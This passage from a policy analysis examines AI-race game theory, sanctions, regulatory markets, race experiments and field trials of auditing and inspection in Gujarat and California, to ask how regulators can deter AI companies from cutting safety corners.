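- If both are unsafe, each gets (1 − p_r) × sB/2W.

With a prize worth 100 per round, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, a developer's payoffs are:

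| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore unsafe and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been safe.

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when (1 − p_r) × s is less than 1, that is, when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to predict what developers will do. They modelled a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, tend to copy whoever is earning more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. In a large population of this kind, safe development tends to prevail if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a property called "risk dominance". Here that requires p_r to exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

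The two conditions divide the possible levels of risk into three zones. For s = 1.5 they are:

- **Innovation zone**, p_r below 0.33. Developers are unsafe, and collectively they earn more that way.
- **Dilemma zone**, p_r from 0.33 to 0.78. Developers would collectively earn more by being safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.
- **Compliance zone**, p_r above 0.78. The risk is so high that safety spreads without any regulation.

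The payoffs also divide the dilemma zone at a p_r of about 0.67. Above that value, developers who are all safe have no reason to change, so a regulator might only have to get them there once. At 0.7, for example, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, but would earn 50 by staying safe. Below 0.67, each developer gains by defecting from a safe group, so the regulator has to keep enforcing safety.

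In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Han and colleagues included developers who do this in their model, but these developers did not change the outcome of a short race. By the time such a developer retaliates, its unsafe rival already has a lead and wins the prize.

### Penalties on current revenue

The model represents regulation as a chance, in each round, that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing from the market in that round. In a short race this has almost no effect. With b = 4 and s = 1.5, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 per round from the market, while the prize is worth 150 per round to it before accounting for the risk of disaster. Even certain detection would remove less than 2% of the combined amount. The result was the same when a developer lost its market income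 for several rounds after being found out.

This is the earlier problem of a fine that is small compared with the prize, but here the prize's size relative to current revenue depends on the length of the race. In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income matters far more. Detection then has a strong effect, and Han and colleagues found little unsafe conduct whenever the detection rate or the risk of disaster was high enough. A fine set as a percentage of turnover should likewise deter more in a long race than in a short one.

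For long races, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking when p_r is between two thresholds. With no monitoring, b = 4 and c = 1, developers collectively gain from safety only if p_r is above 0.5, but developers who begin safely and copy their rivals can prevail over unsafe ones once p_r is above 0.25. Between these values, developers are more careful than is good for their joint income.

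### Slowing down an unsafe rival

If speed decides a short race, a sanction should work better when it slows the offender. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. In practice, a developer might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

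Punishment can work even if a safe developer must halt its own work to stop an unsafe rival completely. The safe developer gives up very little, because it was going to lose the prize to that rival anyway, while the rival loses a prize it expected to win. Developers who punish in this way have the advantage over unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone.

Weaker punishments cover part of the zone. If a punishment takes the same amount of speed, x, from both sides and x is less than s, developers who punish have the advantage when:

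p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r = (W − x)/(s − x)

(The printed formula has 2Wr instead of 2W/r, but only division gives the correct thresholds for the weakest and strongest punishments.) With s = 1.5 and W = 100, a punishment that cuts the unsafe developer's speed by three-quarters lowers the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.56.

Unsafe conduct doesn't disappear permanently, however. Once everyone is safe, developers who would punish a violation earn as much as those who wouldn't, so those who wouldn't can become common by chance. Unsafe developers can then take over until those who punish return. In Tsebelis's model, police similarly patrolled less once drivers stopped speeding, but they chose to do so, whereas here developers willing to punish become rarer by chance.

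### When sanctions suppress useful innovation

A punishment that slows a rival much more than it slows the punisher can lead developers to act safely even in the innovation zone, where they would collectively earn more by taking the risk. Suppose punishing a rival reduces its speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own speed from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race, so safe conduct can spread even when a disaster is unlikely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because society gets the technology later and avoids only a small risk.

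The weight this result deserves depends on whose losses are included. "Social welfare" in these models is the developers' average payoff, and in the basic version a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's earnings but causes the public no losses. If s is 4, the innovation zone extends up to p_r = 0.75, so a 50% chance of disaster would be a risk worth taking by this measure.

The result is sensitive to whether harm outside the race is counted. Suppose a disaster also harms people outside the race by h times the value of the prize. Safety is then better for society when p_r exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5 and h = 10, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.03. Developers behave as before because they don't bear the extra harm, so the dilemma zone now runs from 0.03 to 0.78. Over-regulation is still possible, but only for models with very little chance of causing a disaster.

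The same paper considers rewards, where a safe developer slows itself down to speed up another safe developer. Sharing knowledge or staff might have this effect. If the reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers who give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones once p_r exceeds about 0.44 (at s = 1.5). Developers who give rewards help safety spread, but they remain rare because other safe developers accept rewards without giving any.

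In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards did, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient by much more. Rewards did not cause over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. This is sensible if the main danger is slowing down harmless work. But if the unknown risk might include a catastrophe for the public, the uncertainty is a reason to use sanctions, the stronger tool.

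### Punishing only broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a sanction that would not affect low-risk work. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both sides agree. A rival or an outside institution can then slow down a developer that commits but acts unsafely. A developer that openly refuses to commit is not punished for acting unsafely.

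Developers willing to commit to safety will race unsafely against those that refuse, so a developer that wants a safe opponent must also commit and expose itself to punishment if it breaks the commitment. In the dilemma zone, this arrangement generally produced less unsafe conduct than punishment without commitments. In the innovation zone, developers could decline to commit and take risks, so over-regulation disappeared. Commitments worked less well when punishing developers that broke them was expensive, and some developers then promised safety and broke their word.

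Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Punishing every unsafe developer caused over-regulation, and halving the punishment reduced over-regulation but left more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. Punishing only developers that broke their commitments improved safety in the dilemma zone without discouraging risk-taking elsewhere.

California's SB 53 also penalises broken promises, but it lacks the model's incentive to make them, because a company that publishes a vague framework doesn't automatically face less careful rivals. In the model, the freedom to refuse to make a promise is a benefit because it protects innovation that is good for the developers. Where a disaster would mainly hurt the public, that freedom lets a developer impose the risk on others as long as it is honest about it.

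### Adding an inspector

In the models above, developers usually know who has been unsafe. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds inspectors who can miss violations. It studies "regulatory markets", a proposal in which AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet safety targets set by the government.

A private regulator first decides whether to invest in good evaluation tools and staff. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with probability p_h, while a low-quality one never does. The companies see which type they face before they choose how to behave. A company that gets caught must slow to a fraction φ of the safe speed, but it might still win the race if φ is above zero.

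The simplest case assumes that a caught company stops completely (φ = 0) and that safety precautions cost nothing apart from time. In units of B/W, the payoffs are:

- If both companies are safe, each gets 1/2.
- If one is unsafe, the safe one gets p_h, since it wins only if the regulator catches its rival.
- The unsafe one gets (1 − p_r)(1 − p_h)s.
- If both are unsafe, each gets (1 − p_r)(1 − p_h²)s/2.

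Safety prevails under the risk-dominance test when:

1 + 2p_h > (1 − p_r) × s × (1 − p_h)(3 + p_h)

The payoffs used here correct those in the published preprint, which omits s from the payoff of an unsafe company facing a safe one. The preprint also appears to reverse the inequality that determines when safety prevails without detection. With both corrections, setting p_h to zero gives p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), the condition in the original race model.

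With a 50% risk of disaster and s = 1.5, safety prevails once the regulator catches more than about 33% of unsafe companies. With s = 1.8, this threshold rises to about 41%, because cutting corners gives companies a bigger lead. As with the delayed releases discussed earlier, the size of the prize makes no difference.

A weaker sanction raises these thresholds. If a caught company can continue at half the safe speed, the required detection rate at s = 1.5 rises from a third to about half. Bova and colleagues preferred this half-speed assumption because governments find it hard to bar powerful companies from markets where they are established. Their example is Microsoft, which faced antitrust action and still operates in the same markets.

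In this model, the regulator also has to catch a violation before the race ends, so a later audit that finds skipped tests doesn't count as detection. The relevant figure for a real regulator is therefore the share of violations it can prove in time to take away the violator's lead.

Bova and colleagues also looked for the detection rate that would make companies act safely in the dilemma zone without changing their behaviour in the innovation zone. A rate of around 0.6 fitted best when caught companies ran at half speed, but this figure depends heavily on the sanction. At the boundary between the two zones, (1 − p_r) × s is exactly 1, so the condition no longer depends on the speed advantage, and the best fit is about 0.45 if caught companies stop completely.

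Both numbers come from a model where detection can be too high because it stops developers from taking risks that benefit them, so a regulator shouldn't treat either as a limit on how many violations it tries to catch. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20% of the social benefit of getting the technology early, regulation improved welfare much more. They concluded that when such harms are large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern and higher detection rates are justified.

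### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Good inspection is expensive, so a private regulator needs a reason to invest in it. Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses a violation.

Bounties fail to keep companies behaving safely because companies can see how good their regulator is, even though paying only for results seems efficient for the government. When companies face a high-quality regulator, they behave safely, so the regulator catches no violations and earns no bounty to cover the expensive tools it bought. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

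The payoffs below use the main example in the paper, where high quality costs the regulator 1, the payment is 1.2 and p_h is 0.6:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

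Under the bounty, the regulator does better with low quality in every row. A larger bounty would make high quality worthwhile only in the second row, where companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, and it would have to exceed about 1.67. In the third row, where inspection deters companies from being unsafe, a high-quality regulator never collects the bounty, so it loses 1 however large the bounty is.

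The vigilant payment makes high quality the better choice in the third row, by 0.2 to 0. In the simulations, high-quality regulators became common in the dilemma zone and unsafe conduct fell, but some regulators still became complacent. As the first row shows, if companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment and saves the cost of good tools. Once enough regulators choose low quality, unsafe companies can return.

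Unlike the inspector's payoffs in the earlier inspection game, vigilant payments reward regulators for deterring violations as well as catching them. But the government has to find out which violations the regulators missed, and the model assumes that it always does. A simple extension shows that if the government discovers a missed violation with probability m, the payment must exceed 1/m to make high quality worthwhile for regulators. If m is 25%, the payment must exceed 4, compared with 1 when the government discovers every missed violation. The government therefore still needs its own staff who can test advanced models.

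Bova and colleagues point out that some arrangements act like bounties without being called that. For example, auditors might win future work if they are known for exposing violations. But companies may also pay more to regulators they expect to be lenient. This problem seems more pressing for AI audits if developers choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor can then lose business by being thorough.

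The paper also compares private regulators with a government regulator that always inspects at the same high quality. Unlike the private regulators, the government regulator removed all unsafe conduct from the dilemma zone, but it caused much more over-regulation. Private regulators stopped investing where their inspections couldn't change what companies did. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard under uncertainty, although it is less attractive if the public would bear most of the harm.

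### More rivals

There are more than two frontier developers, and adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues found that with N developers in a short race, safety spreads only if:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. The level of risk above which they would collectively prefer safety remains at 0.33 in all three cases. Industry self-restraint is fragile because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins the race even if all the others are careful.

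Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 working paper, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people). As more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the chance of a catastrophe rises.

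In this model, a catastrophe harms every company, whichever one caused it. A company that drops out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes and gives up its own chance of winning, so companies may keep racing even when the expected value of the technology has become negative.

By the same logic, companies can benefit from a rule that binds them all. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while continuing to invest heavily. Enforcement would then make each company afraid of being caught and also give it some assurance that its rivals are testing properly.

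The researchers found, however, that limiting companies' access to computing power or other resources doesn't always improve safety and can make it worse. Where there are few competitors, giving them more resources can help because they then have enough to work on safety and capability together. A large fine may similarly weaken the testing it was meant to improve if the company responds by cutting its safety budget to protect its release schedule.

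### Weak rules on downstream companies

Often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

In the simplest version, the general developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then make it safer. The final product earns revenue in proportion to its safety, and the two companies share that revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

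Suppose the general developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and all the other constants in the model equal 1. Without regulation, the general developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25, the specialist raises it further to 0.5, and each earns a profit of about 0.19. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The general developer can then leave all the safety work to the specialist, because the law obliges the specialist to reach 0.4 even without help. The general developer's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

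Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. The proof covers the version of the model where companies choose only a level of safety, but simulations in which they also invest in performance produced the same effect. A rule can't make the finished product less safe if its minimum is at least as high as the level of safety the companies would have reached without the rule.

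Rules that cover both companies can benefit both. In the same example, suppose the regulator requires the general developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a binding rule, the general developer couldn't rely on the specialist's promise, because once the general developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it agreed.

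The model assumes that companies always obey the rule, so the backfiring results from which companies the rule covers, not from weak enforcement. Inspecting specialists more often would not restore the general developer's investment. The European and American laws described earlier avoid the simplest form of this problem because they place safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. A government would create that problem by replacing those duties with modest requirements for the companies that use the models.

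### What a regulator would have to know and control

The race models need values for s and p_r, but nobody knows either with much confidence. If s is 1.5 and estimates of p_r range from 0.2 to 0.6, the race could be in the innovation zone or the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues relate this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, by which time it is hard to control. A good estimate of p_r may therefore not be available until the race is over.

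The models also have only two kinds of company, SAFE and UNSAFE, and the inspector never punishes a safe one by mistake. In practice, experts can disagree about whether a test was adequate, so an inspector could sanction a safe company. Such mistakes would raise the required detection rate, just as they weaken the effect of fines.

The assumption that developers copy successful rivals is also doubtful when the developers are a handful of large companies. Bova and colleagues accept that such companies may plan ahead more and imitate less, but consider the approach a useful first approximation. Experiments with people playing a similar race provide a separate check on this approach.

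The most serious omission is a rival that the regulator can't reach. Bova and colleagues say that their model relies on good regulators affecting all companies equally, and that large economies are unlikely to enforce rules that put them behind their rivals. Under their payoffs, if a regulated developer faces an unsafe foreign rival that is never inspected, it loses the race and gets nothing by being safe. If it is unsafe, it has some chance of tying with the rival, and if it is caught and has to stop, it gets nothing, the same as if it had been safe.

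Being stopped therefore leaves this developer no worse off than being safe would. With s = 1.5, p_r = 0.5 and a prize worth 100 per round, cutting corners is worth 25 when the detection rate is one-third, and still almost 4 when it is 90%. The incentive would disappear only if detection were certain. The same sanction worked at a detection rate of one-third when both companies were under the regulator's control.

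A large enough fine could still deter the developer, since the company has money to lose regardless of who wins. The regulator could also ban the foreign rival's model from the domestic market until the rival shows that it has tested the model properly. This would give the safe developer something to win, but how much depends on the size of that market and whether customers can get the foreign model anyway.

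## Controlled experiments on racing, punishment and auditing

In the race models, developers copy whoever earns more, and in the deterrence models, they weigh a gain against an expected penalty. Researchers can test these assumptions by putting people in a simplified version of the situation, changing one feature and comparing the results. The closest evidence for AI comes from experiments in which strangers played a race game for small sums or students decided whether to obey an invented regulation, and from trials in which regulators changed how they audited or inspected real workplaces.

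### An AI race played for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the formal race model into a two-player online game. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of stopping after each round.

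Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a token or two in each round, and Unsafe paid more than Safe whatever the rival did. The only drawback of Unsafe was the risk of a setback, in which the winner, or either player in a tie, lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version faced a 30% risk.

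The researchers preregistered their main predictions, putting them on public record before collecting any data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

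In the 10% version the share was 64%. The researchers added that version after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the versions is not statistically significant.

The scoring rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The figures below are the tokens a player can expect to earn against a rival that always chooses Safe. They assume nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

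| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Choosing Unsafe in every round becomes a poor choice as the maximum risk rises, but choosing it once remains very profitable because it wins the race and adds only a ninth of the maximum risk. Participants chose Unsafe far more than once. Many of their rivals were also choosing it, so staying ahead took more than one Unsafe round.

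A fine that starts near zero and grows with each violation would have the same weakness, since a developer may need only one well-timed violation to launch first. The game suggests that fines designed for marginal deterrence also need to be substantial for the first violation.

### Reacting to the rival

The clearest pattern in the data is exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. Using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.61, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.8. For a participant who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%. (This estimate is for participants who had just chosen Safe themselves, with the race roughly level.)

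The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. The preregistered regression, which lets pairs differ in their general tendency to choose Unsafe, gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (an odds ratio of 1.3), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also caution against treating their estimates as causal, because a rival's last move depends on both players' earlier moves.

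If the larger estimate were causal, enforcement against one developer would also make its rivals somewhat safer. For example, if a policy directly lowered each player's chance of choosing Unsafe by 10 percentage points, the total fall would be about 12 points, with the extra 2 points coming from each player's reaction to the other's improvement.

The evidence that falling behind leads participants to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the four main regressions that include race position, when both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for a participant one step behind than for one who was level (p = 0.048). A similar regression gave a smaller effect that was not significant, and the two simpler regressions gave estimates with the opposite sign. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders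 were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the people most inclined to take risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model like those in the formal race literature. When players in the model strongly favour whatever earns most, they always play Unsafe in the 10% version, start with Unsafe and then copy the rival in the 60% version, and start with Safe and then copy the rival in the 90% version. The model fitted participants' choices better when earnings had so little influence that a player comparing two strategies would switch to one earning ten more tokens only 52% of the time. Some of this noise is unsurprising, because participants played the race once and had no chance to learn which strategies earned more. A company with analysts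 and months to plan might behave more like the model's players who strongly favour whatever earns most.

The experiment had no regulator or fines, so it bears on deterrence only by analogy, with the setback standing in for a penalty that confiscates everything. Players who chose Unsafe broke no rule, and people may react quite differently to bad luck than to punishment for breaking a rule.

Adding enforcement to the game would be straightforward. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the page for the project behind the experiment, describes plans to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements, but the only output it lists is Bova and colleagues' theoretical paper on paying auditors. The payoffs above give a prediction to test. Against a Safe rival in the 90% version, playing one Unsafe round is worth about 40 tokens more than playing none. If that round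 had a 50% chance of being detected, the fine would have to be about 81 tokens, most of the prize, to make it unattractive.

### Large fines against likely ones

Laboratory studies of ordinary rule-breaking do include fines. Unlike most real enforcement records, they can also show whether a small chance of a large fine deters more or less than a large chance of a small one when the expected fine is the same.

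Friesen's 2009 working paper *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, published in a journal in 2012, reports an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, students received a profit and could either pay to comply with a regulation or violate it and risk an inspection. Violators who were inspected always paid a fine. Students knew the cost of complying, the chance of inspection and the size of the fine. One randomly chosen round counted towards their real earnings, which averaged 30 Australian dollars.

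Both tools increased compliance. When complying cost $5 and the fine was $20, 7% of students complied with no chance of inspection, 21% with a 10% chance, 33% with a 20% chance and 79% with a 30% chance. People who cared only about their average earnings would all have switched to complying between 20% and 30%, where the expected fine passes the cost of complying. Compliance rose most in that range, but some students complied at lower chances of inspection, when violating would have earned them more on average, and about a fifth still violated at 30%, when complying would have earned them more.

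The next table shows how students responded when the expected fine stayed the same but its composition changed. Complying cost $5 throughout.

| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

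Larger, rarer fines generally produced more compliance, though not in every comparison. Over the 16 rounds in which the expected fine was lower than the cost of complying, Friesen estimated that each percentage-point increase in the probability of inspection, with the fine cut to match, lowered compliance by a little under one point. Compliance fell significantly in six of ten direct comparisons and rose significantly in one, from 33% to 49%. Most comparisons showed no significant change when the expected fine was higher than the cost of complying.

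Risk aversion explains much of this. In a separate set of lottery choices, 83% of the students chose safer options than someone maximising average earnings would, and those who made more safe choices also complied more. In the row with the $5 fine, complying cost a student $5 for certain and violating cost at most $5, so complying could never be cheaper, however likely an inspection was. California's maximum fine of $1 million has the same weakness against a large developer.

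In *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, Anderson and Stafford (2003) used a public goods game, in which each player does best by contributing nothing to a shared fund but the group does best if everybody contributes. They fined some of the players who didn't contribute. Contributions rose with the expected penalty, and the size of the fine affected behaviour more than its probability did. An experiment by Murphy and Stranlund, which Friesen also describes, found no difference in compliance between a low and a high chance of detection when the expected penalty was the same.

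### Why criminologists favour certainty

Research on crime suggests the opposite. Friesen summarises studies of crime records as showing that a higher chance of punishment and a harsher punishment both tend to reduce offending, with the chance having the larger and more reliable effect. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist closely associated with this view, tested it with Greg Pogarsky in an experiment on cheating by students, and the risk of getting caught mattered more than the penalty. Friesen objects that the changes in risk and penalty were probably not equivalent, because the experiment compared "high" and "low" levels of each without holding the expected penalty constant.

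This objection applies widely. Doubling the number of arrests and adding a year to a prison sentence are different sizes of change, so finding that arrests have more effect doesn't show which of two threats with the same expected penalty works better. Crime records are also hard to interpret because police numbers and arrest rates both affect crime and respond to it, researchers rarely know how many offences went undetected, and the recorded arrest rate may differ greatly from the risk offenders think they face.

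People also differ in how they respond to enforcement. In an experiment on price-fixing by Block and Gerety, which Friesen recounts, students reacted more to larger fines and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. A taste for risk among prisoners and an aversion to it among students could explain this. But Block and Gerety found no difference between the two groups when they measured attitudes to risk using hypothetical choices, so the explanation remains unproven. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the experimental results on cheating as mixed.

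Being caught also has different consequences in the laboratory, where the fine is the only penalty and the experimenter deducts it within the hour. People who are arrested can lose their jobs and reputations whatever their sentence. Raising the chance of arrest makes these losses and the sentence itself more likely, whereas lengthening the sentence only adds time at the end of it, far in the future.

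An AI developer has lawyers and accountants who can calculate an expected fine, as the students could, so the laboratory results are relevant. But like the offenders, it isn't told the chance of detection, and if caught it could lose customers, staff and government contracts before any fine arrives. Those losses make detection more valuable to a regulator than Friesen's experiment suggests. By Becker's reasoning, detection also matters more than the size of the fine if the developer is risk-seeking.

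The laboratory evidence therefore supports making the fine much larger than the gain from cutting corners. It gives little support for then reducing inspections, because the students knew exactly how likely an inspection was, whereas a developer would have to guess.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The fines in these experiments depended on an inspector who always found and reported the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the factories no longer chose and paid their auditors.

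A court created the existing system in 1996, and its rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report. But plants still chose their auditors and negotiated the price. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

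The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
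- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineering colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how much auditors had misreported. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the independent readings.

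Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system cut that to about 5. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could also compare the same auditors under each. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

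Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a real but fairly small drop compared with how widely readings typically vary. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. Those penalties were a familiar threat in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants at least once in the year before the experiment.

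The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat readings, and without those readings a plant could bribe the auditor it had been assigned. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had some additional effect in the second year.

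### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In a parallel experiment, the same regulator doubled how often its own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants, and assigned the additional visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials.

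The problem was that the extra inspectors visited plants at random and mostly reached ordinary violators, on which the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants received fewer than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten.

The working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), reports that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much, in penalties and required work, as the average inspection elsewhere. Because these plants were inspected twice as often, their expected total cost was roughly unchanged, and they had little new reason to clean up. In the notation used earlier, the regulator raised the chance of a visit without raising q in the cases where it was willing to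 impose a large F.

The 2018 paper also simulates other policies using a model of the regulator's behaviour. In the simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose whom to inspect as when the same number were assigned at random. This figure depends on the model and is not a direct experimental result. The regulator still knew little about who was polluting, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would lower emissions.

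These results complicate the case for committing to random inspections, because purely random visits don't use what the regulator knows. A regulator could instead set a minimum number of inspections for everyone and use the rest on those it has reason to suspect.

### Random inspections in California

Random inspections can work when the inspector acts on ordinary violations. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces in hazardous industries that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival.

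The comparison measures the effect of having been inspected. Before the draw, every eligible workplace faced a chance of selection, so any effect of that prospect applied to both groups and doesn't appear in the difference between them. An inspected employer may have become more careful because it now took enforcement seriously, which is deterrence, or because the inspector pointed out a dangerous machine that nobody had noticed. For AI, the distinction matters less to the public than to theorists, since an inspector who finds a flaw in a developer's biosecurity test has improved safety even if nobody was deterred. But a regulator can't tell from the 9.4% figure how much the threat of an inspection would achieve on its own.

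### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat a trial like Gujarat's with whole companies. Suppose a regulator randomly gave three of six developers a new kind of audit, and all three then tested more thoroughly than the other three. Because there are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the audits did nothing. A regulator could learn more by randomising within companies. It might randomly select which evaluations an outside team reruns, then check whether developers report more accurately when they know a test is eligible for rerunning.

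The finding about auditors should transfer to AI better than any estimate of its size, because auditors want to be rehired whatever industry their client is in. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, but Gujarat's experience with certifying auditors, rotating them and threatening to disqualify them shows that formal safeguards may achieve little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The state could instead collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors itself. Even a very expensive audit would be a minor cost to a company with $40 billion in revenue.

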